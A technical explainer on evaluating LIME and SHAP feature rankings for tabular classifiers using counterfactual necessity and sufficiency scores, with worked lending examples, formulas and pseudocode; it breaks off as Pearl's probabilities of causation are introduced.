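# Testing LIME and SHAP feature rankings on tabular classifiers with counterfactual necessity and sufficiency scores

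## What it means to test a feature ranking for necessity and sufficiency

Researchers use necessity and sufficiency scores to check explanations of machine-learning decisions. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, rank a model's inputs by their importance to a single decision. To check a ranking, a researcher changes the value of an input, reruns the model and sees whether the decision changes. An input can matter because the decision would have been different without it (necessity) or because it is enough to produce the decision (sufficiency). An input at the top of the ranking should score higher on both than one near the bottom.

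### Classifiers and feature attributions

A tabular classifier takes one row of a table, in which each column is a feature, and assigns the row to a class. Lending is the usual example. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a classifier from a public set of 32,581 loan applications. Each has eleven features, such as the applicant's income, age and home ownership, and the loan's size, purpose and interest rate. The classifier outputs a probability of default, and a threshold (0.362 in their case) converts this into a decision. Five separate models contribute to the probability, so nobody can read the reason for a decision off the parameters.

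A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. In one of Pratama and Tseng's worked cases, a 34-year-old applicant with an income of $92,000 asks to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the model predicts a 0.94 probability of default. The attributions, which combine LIME and SHAP, include +0.33 for loan size, −0.07 for loan purpose, −0.06 for income and −0.01 for age. A positive number means that the feature raised the predicted risk. The features are ranked by the absolute value of their attributions, so loan size ranks above purpose, and purpose above income.

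### How LIME and SHAP produce a ranking

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method makes many altered copies of the row, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Each copy gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original row and σ sets the neighbourhood's width, so closer copies count for more. The fit minimises the weighted squared gap between the two models' outputs, with a limit on how many features the linear model may use. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. For tables, LIME draws the altered values from statistics of the training data. The standard software also sorts each continuous feature into quartiles before fitting, as Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, so by default a coefficient for income describes membership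 of an income bracket, not income itself. With that setting off, the coefficient is a local slope.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose that only some of an applicant's features are known. The model's expected output given that subset S, averaged over possible values of the unknown features, is v(S). Adding feature i to the subset changes the expectation, and the change is the feature's marginal contribution to S. The SHAP value is a weighted average of these contributions over every subset S that leaves i out, where M is the number of features:

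φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Using these weights is equivalent to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging each feature's effect on the prediction. The SHAP values sum to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction, so if those are 0.94 and 0.22, the values sum to 0.72.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice the software samples them. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any classifier, replaces each "unknown" feature with values from a set of background rows and then solves a weighted linear regression. This is similar to LIME, and the main difference is the weights. LIME uses heuristic weights, while Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression return Shapley values. Those weights are largest for subsets that contain almost none or almost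 all of the features.

### How far the rankings disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value are different kinds of quantity. They compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign. This is a good reason to test the ranking rather than the raw numbers.

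Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features. They explained a neural network's predictions with six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated on multiple defendants, meaning that features high on one list tended to be low on the other.

Pratama and Tseng recently confirmed on loan data that LIME and SHAP can rank features differently. Averaged over the applicants they explained, the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The rank correlation on the eight shared features (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.43, which is not distinguishable from chance with so few features.

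Some of this disagreement could be sampling noise, because both methods use random draws, but Patel's results suggest that noise is a small part of it. He explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in US census data, then repeated each explanation with new random draws. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Two runs of the same method therefore agreed far more closely than LIME and SHAP did on the loan data, though the datasets and correlation measures were different.

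Averages can also hide disagreement. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, found that LIME's and SHAP's average scores correlated well on three income and credit datasets. But their rankings for individual people, which are what someone turned down by a bank would get, differed significantly on most features.

Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between explanation methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 who met such disagreements in their daily work how they resolved them. Half relied on rules of thumb such as picking a favourite method, and about a third had no clear approach. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) note in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* that the true importance of each feature is hard to obtain for real datasets, so rankings are hard to check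 against it. But the classifier can be rerun any number of times on counterfactuals, which are copies of a data point with one or more feature values changed to see whether the model's decision changes. Necessity and sufficiency are two ways of counting the classifier's decisions on these counterfactuals.

### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and causes

In logic, A is necessary for B if B cannot hold without A, and A is sufficient for B if B always holds when A does. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples that air is necessary for human life and that being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. Neither condition implies the other, since air does not guarantee life and many animals with spines are not mammals.

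These definitions concern general rules, but an attribution concerns one decision about one person. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues therefore borrow from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality, which deals with the causes of a particular event. Here, the event is the classifier's output y\*, and the candidate cause is feature xⱼ having the value a.

- The value a is an **actual cause** of y\* if the row has that value and that output, and if there is *some* setting of the other features under which a gives y\* and a different value a′ gives something else. (Where the candidate is a group of features, no smaller part of the group may do the same job.)
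- The value a is a **but-for cause** if the same holds with the other features left exactly as they are. Changing this one feature in this row changes the decision.

Their illustration is a model with three features, each either 0 or 1:

y = I(0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5)

The symbol I is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. We can read the formula as a lending rule in which x₁ is a steady income, x₂ is owning a home, x₃ is a clean credit history and y = 1 means approval. The rule approves three of the eight possible applicants: the one with all three features, and the two with a steady income and only one of the other features.

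The applicant with all three features scores 0.6, and each feature is an actual cause of the approval. Home ownership counts because, if the credit history had been bad, the applicant would have been approved with a home (0.5) but not without one (0.4). This criterion is too permissive to be much use for ranking, since it puts home ownership on a par with income.

The but-for test distinguishes the income from the house. Without the income, the score falls to 0.2 and the rule declines the applicant. Without the house, the score falls to 0.5, which still passes, so the house is not a but-for cause for this applicant. It is a but-for cause for the applicant who has an income and a house but a bad credit history. Income is a but-for cause of every approval the rule makes.

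Sufficiency is harder to satisfy. A feature value is sufficient if setting it produces the decision whatever values the other features take, and no single feature in this model is sufficient. Income alone scores 0.4. An income and a house together are sufficient, but a ranking lists features one by one. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues expect the same problem with most realistic models, where there is rarely a clear yes or no on both conditions.

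### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

Their remedy, again after Halpern, is to ask how often each condition holds. They define two probabilities over a set of contexts, where a context is roughly one possible applicant:

α = Pr(xⱼ = a is a cause of y\* | xⱼ = a, y = y\*)

β = Pr(y = y\* | xⱼ ← a)

The first, α, is the degree of necessity. Among the cases that have both the feature value and the decision, it is the share in which the value caused the decision. If only but-for causes count, a program can compute this share by changing xⱼ, holding everything else fixed, and recording how often the decision changes. The second, β, is the degree of sufficiency. The arrow means that the experimenter sets the feature to a, whatever it was before, and β is the share of contexts in which the decision is then y\*. Both definitions assume that a feature can change without changing the others. The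 scores that researchers compute in practice approximate α and β, and they differ in how the counterfactuals are chosen.

For the lending rule, we treat all eight applicants as equally likely and count but-for causes. The SHAP values in the table are for the applicant whose three features are all 1, against a background in which every feature is 0. Income raises the score over the threshold in four of the six orders in which the features can be added, and each of the other two features does so in one.

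| Feature | SHAP value | α (necessity) | β (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, steady income | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| x₂, owns a home | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x₃, clean credit history | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Here the ranking and both probabilities put income first, but that agreement depends on the contexts, even when the lending rule stays the same. Suppose that half of all applicants have an income, but only one in ten owns a home and one in ten has a clean history, independently of one another. Giving someone an income now secures approval only if they already have one of the two rare features, so its β drops to 0.19. Giving someone a house secures approval whenever they have an income, so its β stays at 0.50. With this population as its background, SHAP still puts income first for the applicant with all three features, at 0.37 against 0.27 for each of the others. That order matches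 the necessity scores (1.00 against 0.90) but not the sufficiency scores.

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are by construction closer to β than to α. LIME's linear fit can be read as an estimate, near the input, of how much more likely the decision is when the feature has its actual value than when it has another. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) proved in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that the quantity v(S) in the Shapley formula is a probability of sufficiency, as they define it. A SHAP value is therefore the average amount by which adding a feature raises the sufficiency of a random group of other features. Methods that search for counterfactuals are closer to α, because they look for changes that overturn a decision.

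A second example from Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues shows that a feature's necessity and sufficiency can differ. The model is y = I(0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5), the features can take any value from 0 to 1, and the input has both at 1. LIME and SHAP assign most of the importance to x₁, which has the larger coefficient. Yet lowering x₂ to 0.49 changes the decision, as does lowering x₁ to 0.88. For necessity, redrawing x₁ at random from its range changes the decision 89% of the time, and redrawing x₂ changes it 50% of the time. For sufficiency, holding x₁ at 1 and redrawing x₂ preserves the decision 50% of the time, but holding x₂ at 1 and redrawing x₁ preserves it only 11% of the time, so x₂ is much less sufficient than it is necessary.

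### Two meanings of "robust"

Chowdhury and colleagues apply these ideas to classifiers for oil and gas prospects and call their comparison a robustness test. They consider an explanation robust if the most important feature is also the most necessary and the most sufficient, "with necessity and sufficiency scores decreasing as their ranks decrease". The scores only have to follow this order and don't have to reach any minimum. Because a feature that ranks first for one data point may rank fourth for another, the researchers average the scores at each rank over many points.

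Elsewhere in the literature, an attribution is usually called robust if a small change to the input does not substantially change the explanation, as Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Robustness*. To measure this, one explains an input and some close neighbours, then compares the explanations. Kiourti and colleagues object that this tends to ignore the model's outputs for the neighbours. When they added slight random noise to an image, a neural network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. If an explanation changed along with the model's output, that change may have been correct. They propose comparing only inputs for which the model's output also stays close.

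A method can be stable in this sense without being robust in Chowdhury and colleagues' sense. For example, a method that returned "income, then age, then loan size" for every applicant would be perfectly stable, but it would fail the necessity test if changing loan size reversed more decisions than changing age.

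## Generating the counterfactuals: search for a changed decision, or change a feature and look

Researchers make these counterfactuals either by searching for a small change that produces a chosen different decision (an optimised counterfactual) or by changing one feature without aiming for any decision and recording the classifier's output (a forward counterfactual). The two methods can give quite different scores to the same feature of the same classifier.

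### Searching for a changed decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the search as a way to explain automated decisions to people who want to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. Given a row x and a wanted decision y, the method looks for the row c that minimises

yloss(f(c), y) + λ₁ · dist(c, x)

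The first term penalises c when the classifier's output f(c) is on the wrong side of the decision. The second term grows as c moves away from the original row, and λ₁ sets its weight. For continuous features, the distance divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a value and the median), so income in dollars and age in years are on a common scale.

One counterfactual shows one way to change a decision, and there may be several. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore built DiCE, which looks for k counterfactuals at once by minimising

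(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The last term rewards diversity. K is a k-by-k matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant is larger when the counterfactuals are further apart. With two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if d is 1. The default weights are λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.

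DiCE uses a hinge loss for the prediction term, which falls to zero once the classifier gives the wanted decision a probability of about 0.73. A simpler penalty such as |y − f(c)| would keep pushing the probability towards 1, encouraging needlessly large changes. The search starts from random rows and adjusts them by gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps. It can get stuck before the decision changes because the loss has more than one local minimum.

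### Validity, uniqueness and the number requested

A counterfactual is valid if the classifier gives it the wanted decision. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan count the distinct valid counterfactuals and divide by k, the number requested. On four datasets about income, credit and bail, DiCE scored nearly 100% for every k up to 10. Repeating a Wachter-style search from new random starts worked for k = 1, but its score fell as k rose. On the bail data, which has only one continuous feature, most of the ten counterfactuals from this method were duplicates or invalid.

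To test whether a feature is necessary, Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues let the search change only that feature and record what share of the requested counterfactuals it finds. This limits the score of any feature that has fewer alternative values than the number of counterfactuals requested, though continuous features are not limited in this way. If eight are requested, a yes/no feature can supply at most one, because it has only one other value, so it cannot score above 12.5%. The loan grade in their lending data has seven levels, so it can supply at most six of the eight and cannot score above 75%.

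A search also doesn't measure how much of a feature's range would change the decision, because it only has to find a few values that do. In the earlier example with two continuous features, redrawing x₁ changed the decision more often than redrawing x₂ (89% against 50%). When DiCE could change both, it altered x₁ in 97.5% of its counterfactuals and x₂ in 96.7%, which makes the two features look almost equally important.

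### Changing one feature and looking

Chowdhury and colleagues take the more direct route. Their procedure works with any trained classifier that outputs one of two decisions:

1. Take a data point and record the classifier's decision.
2. Choose one feature, xⱼ.
3. Make n copies of the point, each with a slightly different value of xⱼ and every other feature unchanged.
4. Run the classifier on all n copies, with no target decision.
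5. Record which copies got a different decision from the original.

The necessity score is based on the share of decisions that change. To measure sufficiency, the researcher instead copies the feature's value from a reference point into points with the other decision. Either operation can produce unrealistic rows.

The same group introduced forward counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Uncertainty for High Dimensional Tabular Dataset* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), where each one had an uncertainty score to support its validity. The later procedure counts every copy equally. Chowdhury and colleagues call the copies "pseudo-counterfactuals" because they need not be valid or unique.

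If a feature is changed in 100 copies of an input and 70 keep the original decision, those 70 values do not change it. A failed search is ambiguous, because there may be no value that changes the decision or the optimiser may have missed it.

### How well the case against searching holds up

Chowdhury and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding DiCE on tables with many features. Data points are sparse in such tables, so the search may not find meaningful counterfactuals, and each extra feature adds combinations to explore, so the search needs more computation. They assert both points without reporting run times or failure rates for DiCE on their own data. They do show that the forward method runs on a 35-feature table of drilling prospects, with four kinds of classifier and no causal model.

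Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues provide some support for the first reason. They ran DiCE on hospital data with 222 features, 200 of them yes/no entries for patients' complaints. With one counterfactual requested per patient, 99% were valid. With eight, only 68% were valid and unique, and 53 of 200 patients got a full set. On credit data with 20 features, the share stayed at 100%. The two datasets differ in more than size, so the many yes/no features could be part of the cause.

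But searches can also succeed on data with about as many features as the drilling data. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran Wachter's method on small neural networks trained on four numeric datasets with up to 30 features. The method found a valid counterfactual for almost every request, in a median time of 3.6 milliseconds. They requested only one counterfactual at a time, which is easier than requesting several.

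Searches can also fail on tables with few features. Christodoulou and Sun (2026), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, excluded any method if more than 10% of its counterfactuals were missing or wrong. DiCE failed this check on a credit dataset with only ten features, all numeric. They used DiCE's random search because the gradient version did not work with their software.

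The objection about many features is also weaker for necessity than for sufficiency. In the necessity test, the search may change only one feature, however many the table has. In Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues' sufficiency test, the search holds one feature fixed and may change all the others, so the number of combinations grows with the number of features.

Changing a feature and checking the prediction probably takes less computation than searching for a changed decision. With 100 values per feature, a row with 35 features needs 3,500 predictions, and the total grows in proportion to the number of features. A single gradient search can take 5,000 steps, and testing each feature's necessity needs a separate search. Both methods look feasible for a table of this size.

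### Which values to try

A forward counterfactual needs a replacement value, and the result can depend on which value is used. Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 and, given the rest of their row, a classifier approves them if their income is at least $50,000. The table shows how often changing the income leads to a refusal.

| Replacement incomes | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Even grid from $0 to $200,000, the range in the data | 25% |
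| Even grid from $0 to $1 million, after one very rich applicant joins the data | 5% |
| Other applicants' incomes, if 60% of them earn under $50,000 | 60% |
| Even grid from $45,000 to $75,000 | 17% |
| Even grid from $55,000 to $65,000 | 0% |

Every row uses the same classifier and applicant. For an even grid from L to U that contains the threshold t, the share is (t − L)/(U − L), so it depends on the endpoints as much as on the classifier.

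The choice can also reverse the order of two features. Suppose the classifier also requires a credit score of at least 600, on a scale from 300 to 850, and our applicant has 650. Trying scores from an even grid over the whole scale changes the decision 55% of the time, so credit score looks more necessary than income (25%). If only 20% of applicants score below 600, drawing values from the data gives 20% for credit score and 60% for income. An explanation that ranked income first would fail the test if the values came from the grid but pass if they came from the data.

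An even grid covers a feature's whole range, but it gives rare values as much weight as common ones, and a single outlier can stretch it. Observed values are ones that real people have, though using them makes the score depend on the population as well as the classifier. Small steps stay close to the person whose decision needs explaining, but they miss any threshold further away.

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues suggest using all possible values of a discrete feature and a bounded region around the original value of a continuous one, but they don't say how wide the region should be. Chowdhury and colleagues specify only "fine-grained variations", with no range, spacing or number of copies, so another team could follow their description and get different scores.

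Searches also need limits on the values they can try. DiCE's documentation describes a setting for the permitted range of each continuous feature and the permitted values of each categorical one. Widening these limits gives a search more places to find a changed decision, whereas in the forward method the extra values can lower the share of changed decisions.

### Categories, whole numbers and sample size

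A categorical feature with m levels has m − 1 alternatives, so a researcher can try them all. A yes/no feature has only one alternative, so its score for a single data point is either 0 or 1, and only the average over many points can fall in between. The researcher must also decide whether a rare category should count as much as a common one.

Many classifiers take a category as a set of 0/1 columns, one per level. Changing one fuel-type column alone would create a vehicle that is both electric and diesel, or has no fuel type, so the columns have to change together. During its search, DiCE lets the columns take fractional values and penalises sets that don't add up to 1. It then chooses the level with the highest value.

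Features that take only whole numbers need similar care. In the oil and gas data, experts grade seismic signs of hydrocarbons from 1 to 5, so a fine grid over that range would consist mostly of grades nobody could give, such as 3.27. Using only whole numbers leaves four alternatives to the original grade. The original should be left out of the count, because including it would lower the score from 100% to 80% even when all four alternatives change the decision.

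For continuous features, the grid has to be finer than the narrowest band of values that changes the decision. *A Counterfactual Analysis of Interpretations in High Dimensional DHI Data* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which a drilling prospect succeeds only if its data-quality score is between 0.45 and 0.65. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and a failed prospect has a score of 0.7, four evenly spaced values (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1) all miss the band, so the feature appears to have no effect. With a hundred values, about 20% of the prospect's copies succeed.

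If the values come from random draws, the share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of draws. For p = 0.25, this is about 0.10 with 20 draws and 0.014 with 1,000. Twenty draws therefore can't reliably distinguish a feature with a true share of 25% from one with 35% for a single person, though averaging over many people reduces the error.

### How stable searched counterfactuals are

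A search that prefers small changes tends to stop just past the point where the decision changes, so a slight shift in the classifier can change the decision back. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers observed this fragility early on, in classifiers that differ only because of randomness in training.

Kostrzewa and Zięba generated counterfactuals for one classifier, then checked them against 200 altered versions of it, made for example by retraining on resampled data or changing the network's architecture. On average, only 52% to 68% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method were still valid, depending on the dataset, though even the kinds of change with the largest effect altered only about 5% of predictions on test data. Methods designed to survive such changes did much better. Counterfactuals from the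 most reliable one were almost always still valid, but they were two to five times as far from the original row as Wachter's.

Christodoulou and Sun instead generated new counterfactuals each time they added noise to the training data and retrained the classifiers, then measured how far each person's counterfactual had moved. On two synthetic datasets with many categorical features, this distance doubled or tripled when accuracy fell by 25%.

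One of their examples is a 28-year-old in protective services whom a classifier wrongly put in the lower income class. At the lowest noise level, DiCE's counterfactual kept the person's education and occupation and had a capital gain of $40,640. At the second level, it had a bachelor's degree, a different occupation and a gain of $61,569. At the third, the person was 61. Accuracy fell by less than 10% over the four noise levels they show. The search changed occupation at two of those levels and education at one, so a count of which features it changes would also be unstable.

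Some of this movement comes from the search. On a synthetic dataset with two features, Christodoulou and Sun explained logistic regression classifiers with both DiCE and an exact optimisation method that generalises Wachter's. At low noise, the exact method's counterfactuals had a median shift of zero, while DiCE's moved by 82% of the size of the baseline counterfactual. Researchers who use DiCE to score features should therefore repeat the search on an unchanged classifier with new random seeds.

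The instability varies between data points. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) reports that, across ten datasets, counterfactuals were generally more consistent for points with higher aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise that more data would not remove. This doesn't contradict Christodoulou and Sun's result, because it compares points within the same dataset, whereas they made the whole dataset noisier.

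Neither Christodoulou and Sun nor Kostrzewa and Zięba tested forward counterfactuals, but the income example suggests how they would behave. A search for a refusal might stop at $49,900. If retraining lowers the threshold from $50,000 to $48,000, that counterfactual is no longer valid, but the share refused on the grid from $0 to $200,000 falls only from 25% to 24%. On a narrower grid, from $45,000 to $55,000, the same retraining would cut the share from 50% to 30%.

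## Computing the necessity and sufficiency scores

The necessity and sufficiency scores are both shares of counterfactuals, but Chowdhury et al. and Kommiya Mothilal et al. count different things. The same feature can have a sufficiency of nearly one half under one formula and zero under the other.

### The forward scores

Let F be the classifier, and let CF₁(k) to CFₙ(k) be the n copies of data point k, each with a different value of feature xⱼ. Chowdhury and colleagues define the necessity score at k as the share of copies that get a new decision:

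necessityⱼ(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[F(CFᵢ(k)) ≠ F(k)]

The symbol 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging over N data points gives the total number of changed decisions divided by n × N. The score is 0 if none of the values tried changed a decision and 1 if all of them did.

For sufficiency, the researcher picks a reference point r, which supplies a feature value rⱼ and a target decision F(r). K is the number of test points that have the other decision. The researcher copies rⱼ into each of them and counts how many switch:

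sufficiencyⱼ(r) = (1/K) Σₖ 1[F(k with xⱼ ← rⱼ) = F(r)]

If the reference is an approved applicant who earns $90,000, every declined applicant gets an income of $90,000, and the score is the share of them that the classifier now approves. The researcher then averages this score over R reference points.

A global score is the average of a feature's local scores over the data points in a set U:

Γⱼ = (1/|U|) Σₖ |γⱼ(k)|

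Here γⱼ(k) is the local necessity or sufficiency score at point k, and |U| is the number of points. Taking the absolute value of γ doesn't change these scores, which are never negative, but it would matter for attributions, where positive and negative values could otherwise cancel.

In pseudocode, the whole calculation is:

```
for each feature j:
    flips = 0
    for each test point k:
        for each of n new values v, none equal to k[j]:
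            if F(k with feature j set to v) != F(k):
                flips = flips + 1
    necessity[j] = flips / (n * N)

    total = 0
    for each reference point r:
        others = test points whose decision differs from F(r)
        switched = number of points k in others with
                   F(k with feature j set to r[j]) == F(r)
        total = total + switched / size(others)
    sufficiency[j] = total / R
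```

Using more reference points improves the reliability of the sufficiency score only to a limited extent, because references with the same decision are all tested on the same opposite-decision points. If only 20 test points were declined, every approved reference's feature value would be copied into those same 20 points, and the score would depend heavily on which points they were.

### How many model calls the scores need

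Chowdhury and colleagues' drilling data has 35 features and 101 test points. They don't state n, the number of changes per feature and point, but if it were 20, computing necessity would take 35 × 101 × 20 = 70,700 model calls, plus 101 for the original decisions. Each call predicts one row, and most software can process many rows at once.

The number of classifier calls needed to compute sufficiency depends on how the decisions split. If every test point serves as a reference, and s of the 101 points receive one decision and the rest the other, each feature needs 2 × s × (101 − s) calls. The maximum is 5,100 per feature, or 178,500 for all 35 features. Repeated values reduce the total, because references with the same value produce identical copies that need only one call. For a feature graded from 1 to 5, running every test point at every grade takes 505 calls, which is enough to compute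 both the necessity and sufficiency scores.

Searching takes more computation. Scoring the necessity of 35 features at 101 points requires 3,535 separate searches. If each ran to DiCE's limit of 5,000 steps, the total would be about 17.7 million steps, and scoring sufficiency would double it. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues reduced the work by testing 200 points per dataset and only the features that LIME or SHAP ranked in the top three, with all the remaining features as a benchmark.

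They used a search partly because they considered it computationally prohibitive to calculate the degree of necessity, α, directly. Judging by the number of forward passes, this seems true for groups of features but not for single features. The 35 features form 595 pairs, and trying 20 values of each feature in a pair gives 400 combinations, so scoring every pair at 101 points would take about 24 million model calls.

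### The search-based scores

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues request a fixed number of counterfactuals, nCF, for each of N test points. For necessity, the search may change only xⱼ:

necessityⱼ = (unique valid counterfactuals found by changing only xⱼ) / (nCF × N)

For sufficiency, they hold xⱼ at its original value and let the search change everything else. If the search then fails, the value of xⱼ was enough to preserve the decision. One minus the success rate would capture this, but a search can also fail with every feature free, so they subtract from that benchmark instead:

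sufficiencyⱼ = (share found with all features free) − (share found with xⱼ held fixed)

A search shows whether some value of a feature changes the decision, but not how often changing the feature does so. Suppose only one income in a thousand would change the decision for an applicant. The forward necessity score for income is then about 0.001, but a good search finds that income and gives a score of 1. Requesting eight counterfactuals makes little difference for a continuous feature, because even a narrow band of incomes contains eight distinct values.

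The same logic makes the sufficiency score very strict. A feature value can score 1 only if no change to the other features, however large or unusual, reverses the decision. If the search finds one change that does, the score drops, and more features mean more changes that might. Suppose that each of the other features has an independent 10% chance of being able to reverse the decision by itself. In a table with 8 features, the chance that none of the other seven can do so is 48%. With 20 features it is 14%, and with 35 it is 3%. The search can also change several features together, which makes finding a reversal even more likely.

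A search that can change many features therefore nearly always succeeds, whether or not one of them is held fixed. The two shares in the formula are then both close to 100%, so their difference is close to zero. This can happen even when the fixed feature would preserve the decision in most cases.

Failed searches affect the sufficiency score too. If the search finds only 70% of the requested counterfactuals with all features free, no feature can score above 0.7. If holding a feature fixed makes the optimiser get stuck more often, that feature looks more sufficient than it is. The score can also be negative if the search finds more counterfactuals with the feature fixed than with all features free.

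### A worked example with two features

The earlier model y = I(0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5) is simple enough that we can compute every score exactly. We call y = 1 an approval, draw both features uniformly from [0, 1], and score the approved point x₁ = x₂ = 1.

The earlier calculations for this point gave necessity scores of 0.889 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, and degrees of sufficiency (β) of 0.5 for x₁ and 0.111 for x₂.

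The forward sufficiency score leaves out the points that the model already approves. These form a small triangle in the corner of the square, with sides of 1/9 and 1/2 and an area of 1/36, so the model declines 35/36 of all points. Setting x₁ to 1 makes the model approve half of all points (18/36). It already approved 1/36, so 17/36 are new approvals. Dividing by the declined share gives 17/35, or 0.486. For x₂, the approved share is 4/36 and the newly approved share is 3/36, which gives 3/35, or 0.086.

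A search that always finds a counterfactual when one exists gives very different scores. It can change the decision by altering x₁ alone or x₂ alone, in as many distinct ways as requested, so both features have a necessity of 1. When either feature is held at 1, the search can still change the decision by lowering the other, so both have a sufficiency of 0.

| Score at (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
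| Forward necessity | 0.889 | 0.500 |
| β | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| Forward sufficiency | 0.486 | 0.086 |
| Necessity from a perfect search | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency from a perfect search | 0 | 0 |

The forward scores and β put x₁ first, while the search-based scores can't separate the features at all.

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues report the importance that several methods assign to the two features at this point. For Wachter's method and DiCE, a feature's importance is the share of counterfactuals that change it, averaged over several settings for the number of counterfactuals requested.

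| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, median row as background | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Wachter's method | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |

All five rank x₁ first. Wachter's method, like DiCE, gives the two features nearly equal scores, because the searches usually changed both even though changing either one would have been enough to change the prediction. Counting how often a search changes a feature also differs from the search-based necessity score, which allows only that feature to change.

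The SHAP values can be checked by hand. With evenly spread data as the background, the model's expected output is 1/36 if neither feature is known, 0.5 if only x₁ is known, 0.111 if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are known. Adding x₁ first therefore raises the expected output by 0.472, and adding it after x₂ raises it by 0.889. The SHAP value for x₁ is the average of these, 0.681, which is close to the reported 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.292 for x₂.

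The 0.889 is also x₁'s necessity score, and the 0.472 is its forward sufficiency score multiplied by the declined share, 35/36. In this example, SHAP gives equal weight to necessity and a form of sufficiency, which complicates Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues' view that SHAP is by construction closer to sufficiency. With M features, each of these two terms has a weight of only 1/M, and the rest of the SHAP value comes from subsets of intermediate size.

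The result with the median row is sensitive to small changes in the medians. If that row has both features at exactly 0.5, revealing x₁ gives 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, which just reaches the threshold, so x₁ gets all the credit. If the median of x₂ were 0.499, revealing x₁ alone would no longer be enough, and the two features would get 0.5 each.

### What the global average can hide

We can also calculate this model's global scores, using points spread evenly over the square as both test points and references.

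| Points averaged | Necessity, x₁ | Necessity, x₂ | Sufficiency, x₁ | Sufficiency, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved only | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Declined only | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The order of the features is the same throughout, but the sizes of the scores depend on the decision. Changing one feature easily turns an approval into a decline but rarely does the reverse, so both features are highly necessary for approvals and neither is necessary for declines. Because 35 of every 36 points are declined, the global scores mostly describe declines. The global sufficiency of 0.93 for x₁ mainly reflects how easily a low value of x₁ turns an approval into a decline, so someone who wanted to know what leads to approval would learn little from it.

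A more balanced dataset would reduce this problem, and reporting the scores separately for each decision would avoid it.

The split between decisions also shows that the published sufficiency formula is ambiguous. It divides the total number of switches by K × R, which assumes that K is the same for every reference, but approved references use the declined points and declined references use the approved ones. The pseudocode above calculates a share for each reference and then averages the shares, which gives the 0.93 and 0.66 in the table. Dividing all the switches by all the attempts would give 0.63 and 0.37, because approved and declined references each account for half of the attempts.

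### Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl gave the standard probabilistic definitions of necessary and sufficient causes. In his *Probabilities of causation*, X is a possible cause and Y a possible effect. x and y mean that they are present, and x′ and y′ that they are absent.

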